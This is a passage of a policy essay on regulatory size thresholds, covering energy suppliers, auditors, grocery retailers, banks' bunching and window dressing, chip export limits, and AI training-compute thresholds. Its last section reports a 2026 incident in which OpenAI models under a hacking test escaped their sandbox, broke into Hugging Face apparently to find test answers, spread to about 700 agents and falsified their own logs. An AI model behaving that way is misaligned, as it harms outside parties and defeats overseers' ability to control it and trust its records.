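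Ofgem's *Reviewing the Consolidated Segmental Statements* (2024) finally dropped the generation test and lowered the household threshold to 50,000 gas or electricity meters. The old rule had outlived its justification, so it met the first test of stickiness, but it probably failed the second because there is no sign that using the rule helped to preserve it. Once Ofgem had time, it changed both the number and the characteristic the rule measured, without a new act of Parliament.

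Ofgem now watches small suppliers' finances much more closely. Its *Supplier Financial Resilience Report 2026* (2026) says suppliers' total capital is well above the minimum requirements. More companies are applying to enter the market, and Ofgem has cut the time it takes to decide on licences from nine months to six.

Ofgem is also considering a new exemption that would free suppliers with fewer than 50,000 household customers from having to offer energy to anyone who asks, so that they could specialise (*Universal Service Threshold Exemption Policy*, 2026). These suppliers would still have to hold enough capital, although the exemption looks like a return to the thinking of 2011. Ofgem also plans to check suppliers' finances as they approach the threshold, according to Net Zero Compare.

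### The Big Four auditors

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have kept their position far better than the energy companies did. When the CMA studied the audit market in 2019, the four firms audited 97 per cent of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London stock market. The study followed the collapse in January 2018 of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company whose accounts KPMG had approved less than a year earlier.

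The CMA recommended that most FTSE 350 companies have two auditors, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. It also wanted the four firms to separate their audit work from their consulting. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, later agreed with the four firms that they would run their audit practices separately by 2024. Here the informal label did determine which firms had to change, although by agreement rather than by law.

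For routine supervision, the Council sorts auditors into tiers, based largely on how many important companies they audit. In 2024 its top tier had six members, the Big Four plus BDO and Forvis Mazars. The Council inspects these firms every year and smaller ones less often. That year it found that 38 per cent of the BDO audits it inspected, and 44 per cent of those at Forvis Mazars, were good or needed only limited improvement. Each of the Big Four did much better. The samples were small, so a few bad audits could change the percentages a lot, but the Council was concerned enough to demand improvements.

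In audit, the main challengers did worse than the Big Four, and the regulator knew this because it had inspected them. This is some evidence against the claim that a famous label must draw attention away from everyone else. Serious audit failures outside the Big Four were already evident in 2019 from the case of Patisserie Valerie, a café chain audited by the smaller firm Grant Thornton.

The CMA's remedy would reduce concentration by giving smaller firms more large clients, but in the short run it could move work to firms with weaker inspection results. Energy policy involved the same tradeoff between more competitors and stronger ones, though auditors have at least had to show the regulator their work as they grew.

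Broader reform has stalled. The government proposed that smaller firms share in the largest audits, and later planned a law to replace the Council with a stronger regulator, but it dropped the bill in January 2026. The Big Four remain dominant despite years of official concern. Large companies choose these firms for their size, reputation and international reach, and governments have been reluctant to impose new costs on business, so the label can hardly be why their dominance has lasted.

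### A supermarket list that grows

British supermarkets also had a "Big Four": Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and Morrisons. The label became out of date in 2022, when the discount chain Aldi overtook Morrisons. This did not change which supermarkets had to follow the Groceries Supply Code of Practice, because the code had never relied on the label.

The code, in force since 2010, limits how large retailers may treat their suppliers. For example, a retailer can't change the terms of a supply agreement retrospectively except in limited circumstances. The code applies to companies that sell more than £1 billion of groceries a year in the UK and that the competition authority has designated. The original list had ten names, including Aldi and Lidl, which were then much smaller than the four market leaders. The CMA added B&M and Ocado in 2018 and Amazon in 2022, and the list now has 14. In June 2025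 the official who enforces the code opened an investigation into whether Amazon had delayed payments to suppliers. A regulator that considered only the supermarket Big Four might not have looked at an online retailer.

The £1 billion threshold has not changed since 2010, although prices have risen by more than half, so it now brings in retailers that are smaller in real terms. The list works well partly because turnover is closely related to the problem, a large buyer's power over its suppliers. But a retailer with £900 million in grocery sales could dominate a small supplier that sells to nobody else, and the CMA cannot designate that retailer.

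## Do firms rearrange themselves to stay outside a category?

A fixed threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it. For example, a retailer with £900 million in British grocery sales has a reason to hesitate before growing past the £1 billion threshold. If many companies stay below a threshold, the category will leave out firms that hardly differ from those inside it. Economists have studied this closely among American banks, which know exactly where the thresholds are.

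### How to measure bunching

Economists call an excess of firms just below a regulatory line "bunching". To measure it, a researcher first estimates how many firms would be near the line if it had no legal effect, using the sizes of firms further away or the years before the law. The researcher then compares this with the firms that are actually there:

excess = actual number just below the line − expected number

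As an invented example, suppose the general pattern of bank sizes predicts 40 banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets and 36 with $10 billion to $11 billion, but the actual counts are 52 and 24. There are then 12 more banks than expected just below $10 billion and 12 fewer just above it. The matching shortfall above $10 billion suggests that some banks limited their growth to stay below it. Without that shortfall, the extra banks might simply be smaller ones that had grown.

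### Banks just under $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act has a $10 billion threshold as well as the $50 billion one that Congress raised in 2018. A bank above $10 billion faces examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a cap on the fees it charges shops for debit-card payments. At first it also had to test every year whether it could survive a recession.

*Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang, Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2016) examines banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. The share of quarterly observations under $10 billion rose from 48 per cent in roughly the five years before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77 per cent in the five years after it. Morgan and Yang found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just under $10 billion also became less likely to cross that threshold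 and stay above it for a year. They did so in 25 of 167 cases (15 per cent) before the act and 16 of 217 (7 per cent) after it. The same bank can be counted in several quarters, so these figures reflect fewer separate decisions than observations.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022), a larger study, reports similar evidence from about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks with at least $1 billion in assets, from 2001 to 2019. Before the act, there were 109 banks just above $10 billion for every 100 just below. Afterwards there were 42. The researchers found no similar change at $20 billion or $40 billion, which have no legal significance, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the drop.

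The evidence at $50 billion was weaker at first. Morgan and Yang had too few banks to tell whether there was an effect, and Alvero and colleagues found a smaller effect than at $10 billion. A better test came when regulators replaced the $50 billion line with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) studied the years from 2016 to 2023, which include this change. Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards, this bunching faded, and the share of banks that grew past $50 billion roughly doubled. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion.

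This movement is hard to explain unless the thresholds caused it. But the numbers are small, and the new thresholds did not stop banks from growing. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

### How little it takes to hold a bank back

Bunching can also reveal what a regulation costs. A bank near the line has to choose between staying smaller than it would like and paying to comply. For some bank, the two will be equally expensive. If researchers can work out how large that bank would have been without the rule, they can calculate the cost of the rule. Alvero and colleagues use this formula:

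c ≈ 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here c is the cost of regulation as a share of profits, and d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. They estimate that the bank in question would have had about $11 billion in assets. That makes d = ln(11/10), or about 0.095, and c about 0.43 per cent. Their own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.41 per cent. A typical bank earns 1.6 per cent of its assets a year, so the cost for a bank with $10 billion in assets is around $660,000 a year. Some banks apparently gave up as much as a billion dollars in assets to avoid that cost.

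A bank close to its most profitable size loses very little by being slightly smaller, so even a modest compliance cost can make it stop growing. Bunching just below a threshold therefore shows that banks would rather avoid a rule, but not that the rule is a heavy burden.

Other methods give very different answers. In one magazine's survey, banks put the annual cost at about 9.9 per cent of profits. When Alvero and colleagues compared the legal, auditing and similar expenses of banks above and below $10 billion, they found almost no increase. They think this comparison understates the cost, partly because a requirement to hold more capital doesn't appear in the accounts as an expense, and because banks that wanted to avoid the costs had stayed below the line. Both points are reasonable, but the 0.41 per cent figure still depends on the model. In the model, each bank settles at one size, whereas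 many banks near the line seem to have been waiting to cross it.

### Delay, then a jump

*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) followed 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015. Only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then crossed it quickly by buying other banks. The banks they bought were larger and riskier than usual. A bank that must pay for compliance anyway has a reason to spread the cost over a much bigger business.

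Marsh and Jacobs, in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis*, found the same split over a longer period. Of the banks with less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010, 61 had crossed that line by the end of 2024, and much of their growth came from mergers. The line was irrelevant to most others, since 95 per cent of American banks have $6 billion or less.

Researchers disagree about whom the delay harms. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below the thresholds increased their lending more slowly. Ballew and her colleagues found a slowdown in investments in securities but no change in lending to small businesses.

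A much lower threshold had a similar effect. In 1995, a reform of the Community Reinvestment Act gave banks with under $250 million in assets a less demanding assessment of how well they serve their local areas. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that banks with $200 million to $250 million in assets then grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly than similar banks, and that the effect appeared in the first year.

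Bunching may sometimes be a desirable effect of regulation. Morgan and Yang point out that if large banks endanger everyone else, a rule may do good by discouraging banks from growing. This argument is weak for a $10 billion threshold, because the failure of a bank that size would not threaten the financial system. It would be stronger for an AI threshold that discouraged companies from training models that were dangerous because of their size.

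### A score in place of a single line

For the world's largest banks, regulators use a score that is harder to manipulate than total assets, because it combines 13 indicators. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, compares each bank with a sample made up mainly of the 75 largest:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

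The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. The Committee averages the indicators in each of five categories (with unequal weights in one of them), averages the five category scores and rounds the result to a whole number. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important. This invented bank is just over the line:

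| Category | First score | After a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 180 | 180 |
| International activity | 150 | 150 |
| Links with other financial firms | 120 | 120 |
| Complexity | 110 | 95 |
| Services that are hard to replace | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **132** | **129** |

The bank can leave the category by cutting one of the five scores in its average by 15 points, which lowers the average by three. The complexity score has three indicators, so a bank that cut only its privately traded derivatives would have to reduce that indicator by 45 points. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the sample's derivatives had a total face value of about €716 trillion at the end of 2024, so the bank would have to cut about €3.2 trillion, or 45 basis points of that total.

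The reward for staying below the threshold is also large. Banks in the lowest tier must hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) equal to 1 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. If the invented bank had €500 billion of these assets, it would need €5 billion less capital by staying out of the tier. But it couldn't be certain of staying out, because supervisors can in exceptional cases add a bank that scores below 130.

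### Smaller on 31 December

Most of the indicators record a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank could therefore shrink in December, receive a lower score and grow again in January. Regulators call this "window dressing". Each score is a share of the total, so when one bank shrinks, other banks' scores rise (ECB, 2023). A bank that expects its rivals to shrink has another reason to do the same.

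*Is window dressing by banks systemically important* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tracked 166 European Union banks each quarter from the end of 2014 to early 2020. At year-end, scores fell by about 5 points across all the banks. Designated banks' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average, and some fell by more than 70. The researchers estimated that without these reductions, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment in at least one year, with three joining the list and ten moving to a higher tier. Together, the 13 banks avoided holding about €31 billion of capital.

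Studies by central bank economists broadly agree that designated banks lower their scores. According to Garcia and colleagues, Behn and others at the European Central Bank found that designated banks' scores fell by about 12 points more than those of other euro-area banks. Berry and others at the Federal Reserve found that designated American banks mainly cut derivatives, and cut them more after the scoring system began. *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか*, a post on the Japanese blog himaginary (2025), quotes the abstract of a study by Pliszka and Schlam of Germany's central bank. They found that designated banks' year-end cuts were about twice as large as other banks' and were largest among banks near the edge of a tier or with high capital surcharges.

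Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, including taxes and fees that depend on year-end figures. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* argues that a fall common to designated and undesignated banks can't be window dressing, because undesignated banks have nothing to gain. This is a good reason to look only at the extra fall among designated banks. But some undesignated banks do gain, like the one in the example, which is undesignated at 129 because it shrank.

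The Basel Committee's own research attributed around half of the observed contractions to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that in 2024 the Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages, preferably daily ones. The industry associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA replied that the evidence was not robust. But Garcia and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which much of American banks' window dressing disappeared after regulators began to use quarterly averages.

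An AI developer can't window-dress compute it has already used, and California's revenue test covers a whole year. The more relevant lesson from the banks is that a company's category can depend on both what it does and how a regulator measures it.

### Chips made to fit the limit

Computer chips provide a well-known case of an AI product made to fit a legal limit. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

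Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition and added a test of processing power relative to the chip's area, which brought both modified chips under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory, so it was useful for running finished models. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to let sales resume.

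Nvidia openly designed the A800 chip to stay outside the restricted category, and the chip complied with the rule as written. The rule restricted only chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one, and it chose the one that left processing power intact. Officials took a year to respond, even though they didn't need a vote in Congress.

Nvidia's case is only a partial guide to how AI developers will behave. Nvidia stood to lose its sales of advanced chips in a huge market, while a developer that crosses California's threshold can still sell its model. Buyers and officials can also test a chip's speed, but they can't measure a model's training compute by examining the model.

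### What counts as training compute

The same model can fall inside or outside a category depending on which operations the law counts. For example, a hypothetical developer might train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger "parent" model.

| What the definition counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| The main training run | 7 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning as well | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data as well | 1.05 × 10^25 |
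| Training the parent model as well | 6.05 × 10^25 |

Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, which would put this model below the EU's 10^25 threshold. It is just above the threshold under the European Commission's guidelines, which include everything down to the third row. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, but the model would be far below the state's threshold either way.

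Heim and Koessler have practical reasons for counting only the compute used in the main training run. Research linking compute to performance is based on that run, and many companies may later fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. But they also report that later refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting the compute used for those refinements hardly solves the problem, because if fine-tuning adds 1 per cent to the compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase would, the official total still rises by only 1 per cent.

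Distillation, the technique in this example, is harder to deal with. A law that counted the parent model's compute would cover many modest models, and a developer that used another company's model might not know the figure. If the law leaves that compute out, as the Commission does, the total omits most of the computing that produced the small model's abilities. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

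When a product combines several models, it is unclear what counts as a single model. If a product uses three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no single model exceeds 10^26. Adding the three figures would reflect the resources behind the product, but it could count the same work more than once if all three began as copies of one model. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no agreed distinction between a "model" and the wider "system" around it, and asked regulators to provide one.

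Developers count their own compute, however the rule defines it. Banks also calculate their own figures, but their regular reports let outside economists notice that the figures dipped every December. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, though a single provider's records don't cover work done elsewhere. Until regulators can check developers' reports against such records, they may be unable to tell a false report from an honest disagreement over what to count.

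### Gaming or efficiency?

Proving that a developer kept a model small to avoid a safety law would require evidence of intent, such as planning documents or testimony from staff. Published model sizes do not establish it. For example, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but there could be other reasons for that.

The statistical methods that work for banks would be hard to apply to AI models, because there are so few models. Suppose six of the eight models with compute totals close to a threshold were below it. That is 75 per cent, about the same share as among the banks near $10 billion after Dodd-Frank. But if each model were equally likely to fall on either side, six or more of the eight would be below the threshold about 14 per cent of the time by chance. Many compute figures are also estimates by outsiders, and an error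 may put a model on the wrong side.

Developers have a strong reason to use less compute even where no law applies. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so a method that halves the compute would save about $35 million on one training run, far more than California's maximum penalty for a violation. They therefore treat better algorithms as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. A developer gaming the threshold would accept a worse or more expensive model to stay outside the category. Such choices would cluster just below the threshold, whereas efficiency gains should appear in models of every size.

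Competition also makes it hard for a developer to stay below a threshold for long. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that held its compute at a threshold for a year while its rivals kept scaling up would end up with a quarter of their compute. Unless better methods made up the difference, it would probably wait for a while and then cross, as most of the banks near $10 billion did.

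Gaming the definition and building models more efficiently can both leave a highly capable model outside the category, but they call for different remedies. Lawmakers can close a gap that developers are exploiting by changing what the definition counts, as the American government did with chips. However, if developers need less and less compute to build the same model, a compute threshold will become less useful, even if compute is counted perfectly.

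## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

A fixed compute threshold can become less accurate at identifying the most capable models as technology changes. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets push ordinary models over a threshold that only the best models used to reach, and better training methods let some of the best models stay under it.

### More models above the threshold

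*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning projected how much computing developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of earlier years. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent intervals.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median for end of 2028 | Range for end of 2028 |
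|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

At the median, the number of models above the EU's threshold grows more than fivefold, and the number above the American one about fortyfold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar results from different inputs, such as spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models published each year. It projects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and about 235 by 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give nearly 120 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. This agreement adds only a little confidence, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same few years of rapid growth.

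Actual counts are harder to find. Epoch AI's June 2025 count of 33 models above 10^25 is consistent with Kumar and Manning's starting point. The first model Epoch places above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. A regulator might count differently. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and it leaves out models it doesn't consider notable. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, only 156 were notable. As a threshold falls further behind the frontier, more of the models above it will go unrecorded by anyone outside the companies that built them.

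A regulator would want all 165 models on the list if they were all dangerous. But the EU chose its threshold to cover GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and a developer that uses as much compute today on an undistinguished model gets the same presumption of systemic risk. It then has to argue that the model doesn't pose that risk. A longer list would also cover more companies. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers, and at that ratio 165 models would come from 60.

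### Frontier models below 10^26

The best evidence of the opposite error came in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the disclosure the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

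According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the low figures for training compute include the later stages of training. A narrow definition of training compute therefore doesn't explain them. Kaplan says they are low because better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its own research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

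Neither man gave totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes as an outsider, replied to backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Fable 5.2 is the strongest model Anthropic has released. If Nesov is right, the American threshold still covers the best Claude models but missed others that led the field when they came out.

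A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put the compute of leading frontier models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and Anthropic could both be right if some leading models took 10^27 operations and others less than a tenth of that, but compute would then be a poor guide to which models lead. Each figure also supports the policy favored by its source. Sacks was arguing that a proposed threshold of 10^25 is far too low, while 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

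Even Sacks's figure implies slower growth than the forecasters expected. Growth from 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 10^27 in November 2026 is fiftyfold, or about 2.9-fold a year, while Epoch's median scenario assumed 4.6-fold a year. If the slower rate continues, fewer models will cross 10^26 by 2028 than either forecast suggests, and over-inclusion will mainly be a problem for the EU.

Outsiders' estimates of compute had been too high for some Claude models. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, but now thinks several of those models took less than 10^26. Part of the difficulty is that Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark results when the developer publishes no details about its size, data or chips. This is reasonable for a rough count, but it assumes that a capable model must have used a lot of compute. The estimates therefore can't be used to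 test that assumption, and they will be too high for any developer with unusually efficient methods.

Anthropic is a large frontier developer under California's law if even one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. But it would not have to publish a release report or report incidents for a market-leading Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25. A newcomer whose only model was just as good and used the same amount of compute would have no obligations under the law.

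This casts serious doubt on the 10^26 threshold under the first test of stickiness, which is whether a threshold still separates the most capable models from the rest. It is weaker evidence against 10^25. Anthropic did not say that any of its frontier models took less compute than that, so the EU's threshold may still cover all of them, along with a growing number of others.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

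Researchers usually express progress in algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. To estimate it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then used a simple equation:

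capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods used to build it. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share data and methods, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

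The effect compounds quickly:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (annual factor)^t

The American executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. The table starts from a capability that would have taken that many operations with the methods of the time. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the same capability would take 1/216 as many operations after three years (6 × 6 × 6 = 216).

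| Annual gain | Compute needed in October 2026 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| Ninefold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 years |

At the sixfold rate, this model would also fall far below the EU's threshold, though still above the 10^23 line for ordinary general-purpose models. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, its computing would cost about $320,000. At the same sixfold rate, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in October 2026 would match one that needed about 2 × 10^28 three years earlier, more than 200 times the 10^26 threshold.

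These are illustrations, because the annual rate is very uncertain. The estimates from the first two Llama families were about fivefold and fourfold. The estimate from the third was twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues could not explain and regarded with suspicion. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The ninefold figure in the table comes from a different calculation, in which they followed the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores.

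The arithmetic also assumes that the rate stayed the same for three years and applied equally to large and small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why the second assumption may fail. In his invented example, a new design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, a developer would need more than 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of the compute, to match a 10^26 model, because the improvements would help less at the smaller scale. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this.

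A single scale of capability also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The compute needed to reach a dangerous level of skill in hacking or biology might therefore fall faster or more slowly than the average across skills.

The case against a fixed threshold holds even if the figure is threefold rather than sixfold. At that rate, a level of capability that took 10^26 operations to reach in October 2023 would have taken less than 10^25 by the end of 2025, before New York had settled the final text of its law.

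Leaving the threshold at 10^26 neither keeps covering models of the same capability nor keeps covering only the largest training runs, so a legislature that wanted to update it would first have to choose between those aims. To keep covering models as capable as those trained at 10^26 in October 2023, it would have had to lower the threshold to 4.6 × 10^23 by October 2026, at the sixfold annual rate. Hundreds of models might then be in scope. To keep covering only the largest runs, it would have had to raise the threshold about a hundredfold over the same period, if those runs had grown at Epoch's annual rate of 4.6-fold. A relative threshold, which moves with the largest run, would make the second adjustment automatically, but a model just as dangerous as one it covered in 2023 could later fall outside it.

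### What the total leaves out

The link between training compute and capability was fairly regular while developers improved models mostly through pre-training, but reinforcement learning has made it less regular. In this later stage, a model attempts problems and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The EU and California include operations from this stage in their totals, but each one may add much more or much less capability than an operation used in pre-training. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how their developers divided the compute between the two stages.

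OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. But Faisal reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, after heavy use of reinforcement learning in the two later models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest model. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but other methods were improving too. Both legal thresholds date from 2023, before these developments.

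Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a distilled model's compute total leaves out the training of its parent model. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data to get a clean relationship between the two, but a regulator can't exclude these models because they are on the market. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8, for example, may have learned partly from a larger Anthropic model.

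A finished model also uses compute each time someone runs it, and this amount can vary greatly while the model's training compute stays the same. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first works through the problem in 50,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 10^16. If it does this a hundred times and the user keeps the best result, it uses 2 × 10^18, ten thousand times as much as the short answer.

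The extra computing can make a large difference. In OpenAI's published results for o1, using about a hundred times as much computing per question raised its score on a mathematics contest from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Repeated attempts help most when a user can check the answers cheaply, for example by running a program to see whether it breaks into a test system. Suppose a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is:

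1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

But if the model can't solve the problem at all, letting it try a hundred times won't help. Computing at the time of use therefore adds to what training achieved but can't fully replace it. It also costs money for every question, which matters less to someone with a single valuable target than to a company serving millions of people.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. The paper also discusses "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and a memory and lets it work through a task in many steps. A customer may add the scaffolding and pay for the extra computing, so the company that trained the model may not know how capable the system has become. Counting that extra computing in the developer's total would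 not solve this, because it depends on decisions other people make after the model's release.

### What compute can still show

Compute is still informative about models built at the same time with similar methods. Within each Llama family, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute. With their average value of k, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, compared with 0.30 for a year of better methods. If two developers have the same methods and one uses ten times the compute, it will probably have the better model. The comparison doesn't work across several years because methods improve, so a threshold needs regular revision even if compute is the right thing to measure.

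In their original defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update them and add other measures as the technology and the market changed. *Beyond Training* also accepts training compute as a first screen, despite its criticism of laws that ignore later use. A first screen has to be low enough to catch the models that matter, and the duties it first triggers have to be light. By this standard 10^25 is easier to defend than 10^26, but the EU attaches its full set of systemic-risk duties to it, which puts a heavier burden on developers whose models are included unnecessarily.

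Compute also matters for research, beyond any single model. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI development, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods depends on both researchers' work and computing:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

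In this model, doubling research compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is plausible, because researchers can't tell which of their ideas work without testing them. Tadepalli concludes that the case for regulating research compute is stronger than it would be if AI systems' own labour explained most of the acceleration.

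A company's total computing budget may therefore be a better sign that it will reach the frontier than the size of its final training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers divide their compute between uses. Current thresholds don't count most of this compute, because they apply to one model at a time and, under the European Commission's guidelines, exclude failed experiments.

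A large research budget is a better guide to who will discover new methods than to who will use them later. Methods spread through published papers, departing staff and models that anyone can download, and a company that adopts them doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. It could reach a capability a year or two after the leaders do, using a small research budget and a training run well below any of the thresholds.

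## Which risky developers and incidents have the AI categories missed?

If a compute threshold leaves out some of the best models, a regulator may never learn of a serious incident involving one of them. Laws can also miss dangers when a developer is covered but its duties don't extend to what happened, or when the state has no practical power over the developer. Lowering the compute threshold doesn't help in either of these cases.

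### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a popular online library of AI models and tools, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack with their usual safety filters off. The models got out of the closed test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself before OpenAI had connected it with the test.

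Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack. The groups found that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The groups agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

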